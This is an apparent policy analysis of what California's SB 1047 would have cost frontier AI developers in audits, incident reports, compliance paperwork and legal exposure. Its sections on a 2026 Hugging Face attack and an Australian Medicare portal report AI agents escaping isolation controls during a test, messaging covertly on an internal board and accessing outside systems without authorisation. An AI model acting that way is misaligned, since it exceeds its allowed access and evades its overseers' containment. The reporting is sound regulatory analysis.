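SB 1047's audit would have required both compliance checks and judgment. The auditor would have checked whether the developer followed its protocol, which the bill made easier by requiring objective commitments. But the auditor would also have had to assess whether the developer had taken reasonable care and whether it had released a model with an unreasonable risk. An auditor could have interpreted this narrowly and confirmed only that the developer made a decision and wrote down its reasons, or interpreted it broadly and hired weapons experts to check whether the decision was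 right, which would have cost much more.

Developers would have had to submit the yearly statement of compliance only while a model remained in use, but the audit clause had no such limit. Read literally, the clause would have made a developer keep paying for audits after withdrawing its only covered model. A newcomer might also have needed an audit in the year it trained its first covered model, when it had nothing to sell.

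### The certificate in the June draft

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a stricter system in June 2024. From 1 January 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before it could use a covered model or make it available. The Frontier Model Division, a state body that the August amendments later removed from the bill, would have accredited auditors for three years at a time.

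A certificate can delay a release because the auditor's work comes between the finished model and its first customer. Suppose the auditor needs 20 working days after it receives the developer's final test results. The established lab has 30 working days between internal use and release, and the newcomer plans to release its model as soon as testing ends. The delay also depends on whether the auditor is busy with another client:

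| Working days of delay to release | Auditor free immediately | Auditor busy for 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Established lab | max(0, 20 − 30) = 0 | max(0, 35 − 30) = 5 |
| Newcomer | 20 | 35 |

If "using" the model included using it inside the company, the established lab's staff would also have waited 20 or 35 days to use it. A shortage of accredited auditors would have lengthened the wait, and the developer could have done little about the shortage because the state would have controlled accreditation.

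Updates might have been a bigger problem, because the draft also required a certificate before a developer used or released a "covered model derivative." It excused developers from sending the state a new statement for each derivative but made no similar exception for the auditor's certificate. A lab that updated its model ten times a year might have needed ten certificates, unless auditors had agreed to certify a group of related versions together.

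The yearly audit in the final bill avoided these problems. The developer could keep selling the model during the audit and could schedule the audit for a quiet month. Homewood and colleagues describe several approaches to what a company should do when a reviewer finds noncompliance. Under the minimalist approach, the company delays nothing, while under the more demanding ones it holds off on certain actions until it complies in key areas. SB 1047 did not make any action depend on the auditor's findings.

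A bad audit could still have delayed the next release. If an auditor reported that a developer had skipped half its tests, the developer would have had good reason to run them all the next time, because the Attorney General could read the full report. But the bill already required those tests, so the delay would have come from complying with the testing duty.

### What an audit might have cost

No developer has yet had to buy an audit under a state law on frontier AI, so there is no market price for one. The closest comparisons are two kinds of audit that large companies already buy.

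The first is security certification. According to Homewood and colleagues, Anthropic is certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and OpenAI has committed to outside audits of its security controls. An ordinary company typically pays an assessor tens of thousands of dollars for certification. SB 1047's audit would almost certainly have cost more, because it also covered duties other than security and the bill had no published standard for assessors to follow.

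An audit of financial controls is closer in form to the audit SB 1047 would have required. It happens every year, covers the whole company and ends with a signed opinion, and a very large listed company pays millions of dollars for one. The SB 1047 audit would probably have involved less checking, because an AI developer has only a few covered models, while financial auditors check huge numbers of transactions, often in many countries. But it would probably have involved more argument about what compliance means, because financial auditing has settled rules and a large supply of trained accountants.

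Both comparisons are rough, but together they suggest a fee between about $100,000 and several million dollars. A more precise estimate has to start from the hours an audit would take, because reviewers' fees usually rise with their hours.

Suppose auditors charge $400 an hour on the low estimate and $600 on the high one. On the low estimate, the established lab already pays for a voluntary review, which is plausible because Anthropic had committed to such reviews by May 2025. Extending that review to SB 1047's other duties takes three auditors four weeks. On the high estimate, the lab has no review to build on, and the audit takes 12 auditors 16 weeks. The newcomer needs four auditors for five weeks on the low estimate and eight for 12 weeks on the high one.

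The developer's own staff also have to find documents, answer questions and redact the report. This takes 300 to 5,000 hours at the established lab and 500 to 3,000 at the newcomer, costed at the usual $200 an hour.

| Yearly added cost | Established lab, low | Established lab, high | Newcomer, low | Newcomer, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's fee | $190,000 | $4.6 million | $320,000 | $2.3 million |
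| Staff time | $60,000 | $1.0 million | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Total | $250,000 | $5.6 million | $420,000 | $2.9 million |
| Share of the run's computing cost | 0.05% | 1.1% | 0.35% | 2.4% |

The high estimates assume an audit that examines the developer's judgement as well as its records. Unlike the cost of writing the first protocol, the cost of the audit would have recurred every year.

The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports a state agency's estimate that a Californian programme to enrol AI auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That figure covers the state's spending on supervising auditors rather than the price of an audit, and auditors' fees would fund some of it. Even if five developers paid for the whole programme, they would pay $1 million to $2 million each per year. Their actual share would probably be much smaller, because other companies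 use AI auditors too.

### Too few auditors and no settled standard

SB 1047 would have started its audits before the profession was ready. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published the month the first audit year would have begun, calls for an accreditation programme and rapid growth in the number of auditors. It also warns that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". Several of its authors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems and might gain from more auditing, which makes their admission that the field was immature more convincing.

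One framework defines four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor can see and how far it relies on what the company tells it. Level 1 is the best current practice. At level 2, the auditor gets more non-public information and looks at risks across the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and an auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4.

SB 1047's audit seems closest to level 2, since the auditor would have seen unredacted material and assessed internal controls. Brundage and colleagues considered that level a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, so the bill would have required slightly more than auditors usually provided. But it also required auditors to follow "best practices for auditors", which in 2026 might have meant level 1.

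Few developers would have needed an audit, so the shortage of auditors is less serious than it sounds. If all five developers likely to need one had bought the largest audit in the table, their auditors would have worked 38,400 hours, or less than a year of full-time work for 20 people. But it would have been hard to find auditors who were both qualified and independent. Accountants know how to audit a company but can't judge a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, and the people who can judge it may have worked for the developer or tested its models.

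A joint team could solve part of this problem. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing one of the four largest accounting firms with an organisation that evaluates AI models. The accountants would check records and controls, and the evaluators would assess the technical evidence. The final text of SB 1047 would have allowed such a team, because it did not require accreditation.

The lack of a standard would have been harder to solve. The state's first binding rules for audits were not due until January 2027, with new ones every year after that, so an auditor working in 2026 would have had to guess what the rules would require. Some auditors might have protected themselves with expensive audits that checked far too much, while others might have sold cheap, shallow reviews that did little for safety.

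The bill's drafting would have added to the confusion. The bill required auditors to follow regulations issued under the clause on computing thresholds, but the audit rules were in the next clause. It also let the state fine an auditor for failing to publish the redacted report, although publication was the developer's job. These look like numbering mistakes, and a court would probably have followed the evident intent. But auditors who broke the rules deliberately or recklessly could have faced up to $10 million in total fines for related violations, so a cautious firm might have charged more to cover the risk.

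### Trade secrets and staff time

Developers have good reason to worry about sharing secrets with auditors, who may learn how a company protects its model weights, how it trains its models and when it plans to release them. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is about 12 a year across all public companies, and many of the third parties were probably suppliers other than auditors. The risk for any one audit therefore looks small, though a stolen frontier model could be much more valuable than most of what those incidents exposed.

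An auditor can do most of the job without a copy of the weights. The developer can make auditors read sensitive documents on its premises, record which files they open and give each person access only to the files they need. SB 1047 limited the auditor's access to what was necessary, which probably allowed these precautions, though the bill did not explicitly authorize them. They slow the audit and take more of the developer's staff time.

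Senior managers have to negotiate the audit's terms, lawyers have to check what the auditor may see, and engineers have to be interviewed. Some of this work takes about as long at a small company as at a large one, so Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews may be too costly for smaller developers. They suggest appointing one person to handle the auditor's requests so that several teams don't answer the same question.

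If a yearly audit delayed a release, the most likely cause would be the staff time it took up. Suppose the auditor needs 200 hours from a six-person team testing a new model. The team works 240 hours a week, so it would lose a little over four working days. The developer could avoid the delay by scheduling the interviews after the launch, unless it launches models too often to have a quiet period between them.

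### The Illinois audit

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The yearly audits start in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the requirement as having "no analog in California or New York law".

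The Illinois audit resembles SB 1047's, with several changes that address objections to the earlier bill. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as it read before the governor signed it, lets developers ban auditors from copying or removing material. The auditor needs access to people with expertise in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

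The Illinois audit is also narrower. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law and describes any material deviations. The section the audit covers requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The auditor can therefore spend more time on the company's records and less on whether its decisions were wise.

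Illinois's law requires an audit only for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The established lab would probably need one, but the newcomer would not until its revenue passed that amount, and it would then have at least 90 days before the requirement applied. SB 1047 had no revenue threshold, so its audit would have cost the newcomer $420,000 to $2.9 million that it would not have to spend under a law like Illinois's.

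The Illinois law might also reduce duplicate audits. If a federal law required an equivalent audit, the state could let developers comply with that law instead. The National Law Review (2026) reports that members of Congress introduced such a proposal, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026.

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill two years after opposing SB 1047, which suggests that it did not expect a yearly audit to stop it from building or releasing models. OpenAI had not objected to SB 1047's audit in its 2024 letter either. But it endorsed the Illinois bill as a whole, so the endorsement doesn't show how much the audit would cost. OpenAI might have accepted an expensive audit to avoid a stricter law or to win goodwill, and it may mind the expense less if its largest competitors have to pay too. The endorsement is even weaker evidence about smaller companies, since Illinois does not require them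 to buy an audit.

### California's auditor rules and embedded evaluators

California has since begun building the system that SB 1047's auditors would have needed. According to CIO Dive, Governor Newsom signed two bills on auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. Neither bill requires frontier developers to hire an auditor.

SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", AI auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing risk. The agency must consider whether an auditor has qualified staff and manages its conflicts of interest. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly leaves developers free to operate without such an audit. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI system, an audit that met a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This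 gives developers some reason to pay for one.

AB 1405 is stricter for auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or perform the audits the law covers. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final version only bans them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. The looser rule makes auditing more attractive to people who may want to work at an AI lab later, but it also makes it easier for a lab to reward a friendly auditor.

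These dates support the objection that SB 1047 would have required audits too soon. Even in 2026, the legislature gave the agency more than a year to set criteria for auditors and more than two years to build a registry. Under SB 1047, audits would have begun in January 2026 without the criteria or the registry. Starting audits in 2028 would have given auditors time to prepare and cost developers less in the first two years, but it would also have left developers' conduct unaudited during that time.

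In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further than a yearly audit and pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. An embedded evaluator can notice within days a problem that a yearly auditor may find months later. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue for combining periodic audits with continuous monitoring, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

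The pledges make it harder for these two companies to argue that outside access is too dangerous or disruptive. An embedded evaluator would probably see at least as much as a yearly auditor and take up more staff time. But a company that invites evaluators can choose them, limit what they see and end the arrangement. SB 1047 would have given the auditor a legal right to the material it needed.

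## Incident reports, compliance statements and records

Besides hiring an auditor, developers covered by SB 1047 would have had to report safety incidents, sign statements of compliance, keep records and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. This work would have taken staff time, but developers would not have had to delay a release for it.

### The four duties and their deadlines

A developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. The clock started when the developer learned of the incident, or once it knew enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. The final text from the California Legislature defined an incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of these ways:

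- A model acts on its own in a way that no user requested.
- Someone steals, leaks, misuses or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, or the weights "escape".
- Technical or administrative controls fail critically.
- Someone uses the model without authorisation to cause or materially enable critical harm.

The bill did not specify what the report had to contain.

SB 1047 required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a statement of compliance. The statement had to assess what critical harms the model might cause and how likely the developer's protocol was to fail to prevent them. It also had to explain how the officer had checked the company's compliance, including what the officer had read and which outsiders the company had relied on. Writing the statement might take a week, but a careful executive would want to see evidence for every claim before signing.

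Lawyers would probably also have reviewed the compliance statement slowly, because the company would have had to put its doubts about its own safeguards in writing. The bill's official summary lists only the protocol and the audit report as exempt from California's public records law. Other exemptions might have protected parts of the statement, but a developer could not have counted on keeping all of it private.

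Developers would have had to keep the unredacted protocol, test records and audit reports for as long as the model was available, plus five years. Storing these files costs very little. For a company like Meta that releases model weights, the five years might never have started, since a model stays available for as long as people can download its weights. The bill also didn't make clear how long a company had to keep records for a model it used internally and never released.

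The fourth duty was to provide an anonymous internal channel for staff to report violations of the law, misleading statements about the protocol or a failure to tell employees about known risks. The developer had to update the person who made a report at least once a month on its investigation, show the complaint to uninvolved officers and directors every quarter, and keep the file for seven years. The channel also had to be open to contractors' employees who worked on covered models, which should have excluded the food vendors that Anthropic had worried about in July.

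To send monthly replies to an anonymous person, a company needs a system that carries messages both ways without revealing who the person is. The replies cost little. If a company receives 20 complaints a year, each stays open for three months and each reply takes two hours, it spends 120 hours, or $24,000, a year on replies. Investigating the complaints takes longer, but a responsible company would investigate serious ones even without the bill.

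Staff could also have gone directly to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and the developer could not have stopped them or retaliated. This protection would have applied even to concerns about models too small for the rest of the bill to cover. Developers would have had to tell staff about these rights and check that their confidentiality agreements did not conflict with those rights.

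### Why a release would not have had to wait

Developers would have had to submit a first statement of compliance within 30 days of starting to use or release a model, and then another every year. A new version of the same model would not have needed its own first statement if the developer had already submitted one for the original. Incident reports would have been due only after an incident, and the staff reporting channel had no deadline tied to a release.

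The test records are a partial exception because they were due before first use, but the deadline was flexible, so a developer could probably have finished them later.

The 30 days could still have run out before a public release, because internal use also started the 30-day period. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview 42 days before its system card appeared. If they used it for more than training and evaluation from the start, SB 1047 would have required a statement by 26 March 2026, 12 days before the card. Anthropic would have broken the law by missing that date, but the bill would not have barred it from releasing the model without the statement.

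### The Commerce Department's estimate

The closest official estimate of this kind of burden comes from a rule the US Commerce Department proposed on 11 September 2024, less than three weeks before Newsom's veto. The rule would apply to companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, acquired a very large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months (Federal Register, 2024). They would have to notify the department every quarter and then answer its questions within 30 days. The questions would cover training plans, security, safety test results and who held the model's weights.

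The department estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year in total, spread across zero to 15 affected companies. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each. At $200 an hour, each company would pay about $67,000, which is 0.01% of the established lab's computing budget and 0.06% of the newcomer's.

The department did not explain how it arrived at 5,000 hours. If the total is right but only five companies have to report, each spends 1,000 hours, or $200,000. The average of 333 hours is therefore the lowest that the department's numbers allow.

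Trade associations thought the estimate was far too low. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, wrote that it "vastly underestimates the time and resource intensity involved". SIIA (2024) wrote that its members' experience pointed to considerably more work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) said the work would involve a company's computing, modelling, testing and business forecasting teams, with lawyers supporting each.

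These objections deserve some weight, because the department had already sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024 and some of the associations' members may have answered it. But the associations wanted less frequent reporting, which gave them a reason to stress the burden, and none of them estimated the hours involved. Even if the true figure is ten times the official average, the cost would be $667,000 a year, or 0.13% of the established lab's budget and 0.56% of the newcomer's.

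One attempt to fill the gap used chatbots. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, asked three of them to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours for the first year:

| Estimate | Hours per company | Cost at $200 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 280 | $56,000 |
| Commerce Department, divided among 15 companies | 333 | $67,000 |
| Grok | 380 | $76,000 |
| Claude | 1,140 | $228,000 |

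Rinehart concluded from this test and similar ones on California privacy rules that official estimates are probably too low, but the results for the Commerce rule hardly support that. One chatbot's estimate was below the official figure, another's was 14% above it, and only Claude's was much higher.

The bigger problem is that nobody has ever filled in these forms, so there is nothing to check a chatbot's answer against. Claude's answer might be four times ChatGPT's because it included more staff training and technical evaluation, and what to include is a matter of choice. Rinehart called all the estimates "heroic" and offered the chatbots' numbers as a "gut check". The chatbots' answers are useful for listing tasks that an official might forget, but they are weak evidence of how many hours those tasks would take.

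Rinehart also quoted a much higher figure from Peko Wan, the chief executive of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency: $570,000 to $815,500 a year, or roughly 2,900 to 4,100 hours at $200 an hour. Running that company is not evidence that she knows what reporting costs a frontier AI developer.

Official estimates can be far too low or far too high. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office found that one estimate was as much as $270 million too low and another was more than 12 million hours too high.

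Actual reports would have answered the question, but Commerce apparently never issued a final rule. FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231* lists only the proposal, and Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the executive order behind the proposal as "now-repealed".

### What the Commerce estimate leaves out

The Commerce rule overlaps with SB 1047 mainly in the statement of compliance, since both would have required a developer to tell the government about its tests and safeguards. The federal rule was more demanding in requiring reports four times a year instead of once. It also covered training runs that a company had only planned.

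But the rule did not require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, obtain a senior officer's signature or give staff an internal channel for raising concerns. In comments to Commerce, IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed a voluntary pathway for staff and outsiders to report concerns, and Chaudhry (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, proposed a confidential one for workers.

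The 333 hours is therefore a reasonable starting point for estimating the yearly statement, but not all of SB 1047's paperwork. The cost of incident reports is the hardest part to predict, because it depends on how many incidents there are and how broadly a court interprets the definition. Two cases from 2026 show how much room the definition left for disagreement.

### The attack on Hugging Face

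Fortune (2026) dates the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face to 9–13 July. The agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, during a cybersecurity test, an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. The rest of this analysis assumes that at least one of these models would have been a covered model or a derivative.

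The attack easily fits two of the bill's four categories, because nobody had asked the agents to break into another company and the controls that should have contained them failed. It is less clear that the incident "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm, since the agents were trying to do well on a test and the damage was far below $500 million.

The bill set no minimum for the increase in risk. Suppose the chance of a $500 million disaster is one in a million while the agents are contained and one in 10,000 while they are loose on the internet. The risk is then 100 times higher, though still tiny, and read literally, the bill would require OpenAI to report the incident. Its lawyers could reply that nobody can demonstrate these numbers, and that the agents showed no sign of targeting a power grid or a bank.

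The literal reading seems stronger. The purpose of reporting incidents is to learn about dangerous failures before they cause a disaster, and hundreds of AI agents attacking an outside company is a good example of such a failure. A cautious company would probably have reported it even if its lawyers thought they could successfully argue that it didn't have to.

The start of the 72 hours is harder to determine:

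- **27 June.** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents using an improvised message board to move through its network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The staff on call decided that the test could continue. If they knew enough to recognise an incident, OpenAI had to report it by 30 June.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, without knowing whose. This alone would not have told OpenAI that its own models were responsible.
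- **20 July.** OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack, which makes the deadline 23 July.

The safest date to use for when OpenAI learned of the attack is 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI investigated internally, then asked for its credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been. Counting from 20 July, the incident report would have been due on 23 July. It would have told California almost nothing new, because OpenAI went public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

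A report based on the June alert would have been much more useful, because the Attorney General would have received it nine days before the attack began. But agents moving around OpenAI's own network are weaker evidence of a risk of critical harm than agents attacking another company. The on-call staff evidently did not think the situation was serious, and a duty to report incidents does little if staff don't recognise them. The Attorney General might not have understood the warning either.

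### The Medicare portal

OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The company told the government on 10 September.

This is a weaker case for a report under SB 1047. The bill's rule on cyberattacks concerned critical infrastructure, which it defined by the effect that losing it would have in California, so an Australian health portal would not normally qualify. OpenAI might still have had to report the access under the separate rule on crimes by models acting with little oversight, but only if the access demonstrably increased the risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

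That depends on what the agent could do with its access. If it could view only a few pages, the increase in risk was probably negligible. If it could change payments or copy millions of patients' records, OpenAI would have found it much harder to justify not filing a report. The delay in discovering the access also suggests a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which might have allowed something worse, but the bill required a "critical" failure of controls.

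If the access did count, OpenAI was too slow to meet the bill's 72-hour deadline. Even if it learned the relevant facts on 31 August, the deadline was 3 September, a week before it told the government. If it learned them on 1 August, it took 40 days to tell the government. But SB 1047 would not necessarily have made it tell Australia sooner. The bill required developers to report to California's Attorney General but did not require them to notify the victim.

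### What a report would have cost

Most of the work after an incident is finding out what happened, and OpenAI would have done that without the law. Its technical report on Hugging Face is more than 30 pages long, far longer than what SB 1047 would have required within 72 hours. The law would have added the time needed to decide whether the incident had to be reported, write a short account, have lawyers check it and answer the Attorney General's questions.

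If this takes 40 hours for a simple incident and 400 for a complicated one, one report costs $8,000 to $80,000. Reports on both the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare access would cost $16,000 to $160,000. The higher figure is 0.03% of the established lab's computing budget.

The number of reports matters more. If each of the 100 or more cases in which OpenAI notified an organisation about its agents were a separate incident under SB 1047, the reports would cost at least $800,000 to $8 million. Most of those cases would probably not meet the definition, and one report could cover several linked events, but an anxious legal department might report them all. That would waste the company's time and make serious incidents harder to find among the trivial ones.

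Anthropic objected that a 72-hour deadline would distract the people handling an incident. This is a reasonable concern for a small company, where the person who understands the problem may be the only one who can fix it, but a larger lab can assign someone else to write the report. The distraction also depends on how much detail the state expects. The bill didn't specify this, so a developer could have sent a page of known facts and followed up later.

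### SB 53's 15-day deadline

California's later frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers more time. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the law's incident section, they must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. But if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

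| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary incident | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Hugging Face, if the clock starts on 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |
| Medicare portal, if the clock starts on 31 August | 3 September | 15 September |

The last two rows are based on the assumption that both cases qualify, but the Hugging Face attack apparently did not qualify under SB 53. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". But LawAI, which studies law and AI, called it "far from clear" whether the attack qualified.

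SB 1047 and the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act differ in what they count as an incident. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists four kinds under the Act: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a loss of control that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, according to the California State Assembly. An agent that breaks into another company without hurting anyone, stealing weights or deceiving its developer can therefore fall outside the Act. SB 1047 required only an increase in the risk of critical harm, so it would probably have covered more near misses.

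The extra 12 days make a report easier to write, but a narrow definition of an incident saves the developer more work, because no report is required. It also deprives the state of information about failures that might be much worse next time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and that none of the similar breakouts disclosed that summer triggered the law.

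SB 53 is clearer about what a report must include. The state's form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use. Developers can send corrections later. These rules suggest that a report could take far less than 400 hours. But the state's first yearly summary of incidents is not due until January 2027, so there is little public evidence of how developers use the system.

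In other ways, SB 53 requires at least as much paperwork as SB 1047 would have. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue have to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents, whereas SB 1047 would have protected a developer's other staff too.

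### Paperwork costs for the two example developers

In the low estimate, neither company has a reportable incident, and each spends 100 hours deciding how it would recognise and report one. In the high estimate, the established lab spends 400 hours on preparation and 400 on each of four complicated incidents. The newcomer spends 300 hours on preparation and 400 on one incident.

The statement of compliance takes the established lab 100 to 1,000 hours and the newcomer 200 to 1,000. Storing and organising records takes the established lab 50 to 500 hours and the newcomer 50 to 300, excluding time spent writing up tests, which the earlier testing estimate includes. The staff channel and notices take the newcomer 200 to 1,000 hours. The established lab needs 100 hours for them if it already has a suitable system, or up to one full-time employee if not.

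| Yearly added cost | Established lab, low | Established lab, high | Newcomer, low | Newcomer, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | $20,000 | $400,000 | $20,000 | $140,000 |
| Statement of compliance | $20,000 | $200,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| Keeping records | $10,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Staff channel and notices | $20,000 | $420,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | $70,000 | $1.1 million | $110,000 | $600,000 |
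| Share of the run's computing cost | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.09% | 0.5% |

The established lab's low total of 350 hours is close to the Commerce Department's average of 333, but this is partly a coincidence because the two figures cover different work.

The direct delay to a release is zero on every estimate. A delay is possible only if an incident happens just before a launch and the same people have to deal with both. A 40-hour report would take the newcomer's six-person testing team less than one working day, and a 400-hour report would take a little over eight. The incident itself would probably hold up the launch for longer than the report would.

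## Penalties, court orders and legal uncertainty

Section 22606 of SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General sue a developer that broke any of its duties under the bill. The Attorney General could have asked for a fine, damages, or a court order requiring the developer to do something or to stop. Unlike a fine, a court order would not have required harm or an imminent threat, so it was the bill's most direct way to halt a release.

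### Civil penalties

The final text from the California Legislature tied fines to the market price of the computing used to train the model. The maximum was 10% of that price for a first violation and 30% for any later one:

| | Established lab | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the run | $500 million | $120 million |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $50 million | $12 million |
| Maximum fine, each later violation | $150 million | $36 million |

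A court could have imposed these fines only if the violation caused death, injury, harm to property or theft, or amounted to an imminent risk or threat to public safety. A compliance statement filed a week late would almost never have met that condition. The law firm Pillsbury's summary gave the two percentages without the condition, so a client who relied on it might have expected a $50 million fine for a missed deadline.

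The condition was still much looser than the definition of critical harm. National Law Review described it as covering "significant property damage", but the bill set no minimum amount. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 did far less than $500 million of damage, but it might have led to a fine if a breach of the bill's duties had caused it. The theft of a model's weights might also have met the condition, so a developer might have been sued after its own model was stolen.

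The bill did not explain how to count violations. Suppose weak security, a skipped test and a missing safeguard all contributed to one attack. If a court treated the second and third failures as later violations, the established lab would owe up to 10% + 30% + 30% = 70% of its computing cost, or $350 million. If the court instead reserved the 30% rate for violations after a first judgment, the total would be much smaller. The bill capped fines for related violations at $10 million for auditors and operators of computing clusters, but it set no cap for developers.

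These are maximum amounts, and most developers would probably never have paid them. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of having to pay the maximum fine for a first violation, the expected cost is $500,000 a year for the established lab and $120,000 for the newcomer. California's later law, SB 53, caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Brookings.

### Damages

Damages could have been far larger than fines, because the bill did not cap them. A cyberattack would have counted as a critical harm if it caused at least $500 million in damage, which is ten times the established lab's maximum first fine and more than four times the newcomer's computing budget. The state could also have sought its legal fees and punitive damages, though California courts award punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

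The March draft would have given damages to the people harmed. The final text would have sent fines to a state law enforcement fund, but it did not specify who would receive damages.

Developers would have had trouble passing these costs to someone else. The bill would have voided contract terms that shifted liability to customers in exchange for access to a model. A court could also have made related companies pay if a company had deliberately and unreasonably arranged its subsidiaries to limit its liability, and this would have stopped the state from collecting.

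### Could the state have acted before any harm?

The bill allowed "injunctive or declaratory relief" without making harm a condition. Injunctive relief is an order to do something or stop doing it, and declaratory relief is a ruling on the parties' legal rights and duties. On a plain reading, the Attorney General could have asked a judge to block an unsafe launch before anyone was hurt.

A supporter and a critic of the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions both read it as applying before any harm occurred. Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, which means the injury need not have happened yet. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) quotes Anthropic's warning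 that the Attorney General could enforce the entire bill this way "before any harm has occurred", which Anthropic called "a vector for overreach".

Other accounts mostly agree. thezvi wrote that an injunction was the only remedy when a careless developer had not yet caused harm. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the state could no longer sue over negligent practices before a catastrophe, but could still ask a company to stop a dangerous operation. An article published by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, citing a news report, stated that the Attorney General could seek an injunction only after an event. The bill's final text contains no such limit.

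According to California's Senate Judiciary Committee, the March draft allowed injunctions, shutdown orders and damages only in response to harm or an imminent threat. In this respect, the bill Newsom vetoed gave the state more power than the draft that had alarmed developers in the spring.

The July version listed orders a court could make, including orders to modify, shut down or delete a model, as Foley & Lardner noted. The August amendments removed shutdown and deletion from the text. But the final bill allowed "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", so a judge could probably have ordered a shutdown anyway.

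Calvin described the bar for an injunction as high, but it might have been lower for the state than for a private company. In a 1983 case about a county ordinance that expressly allowed injunctions, the California Supreme Court held that if the county would probably win, courts should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm, and a developer would certainly try to show this if an order delayed its flagship model.

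The Attorney General would also have needed to learn of the problem in time. The first statement of compliance might have arrived after the launch, so the state might have had to rely on an employee, an incident report or the company itself for a warning. OpenAI, for example, warned about Astra's cyber capability 27 days before releasing the model, which would have given the state time to ask for a temporary order.

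Persuading a judge would have been harder. The state would have needed experts to explain why a model was too dangerous to release, and the August amendments had removed the Frontier Model Division, which was supposed to advise the Attorney General on violations. So orders blocking a release would probably have been rare. If the state had blocked one launch in 50 for 60 working days, the average delay would have been 1.2 days, but each blocked company would have waited about three months.

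An order could also have stopped a training run that began without a protocol or adequate security. If each run lasts 100 days, the established lab spends $5 million a day on computing and the newcomer spends $1.2 million. If the chips sat idle, a two-week halt would waste $70 million for the established lab and $16.8 million for the newcomer, in each case more than the company's maximum fine for a first violation. A judge who knew this might have preferred to set a deadline for fixing the problem.

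### How a court would have judged reasonable care

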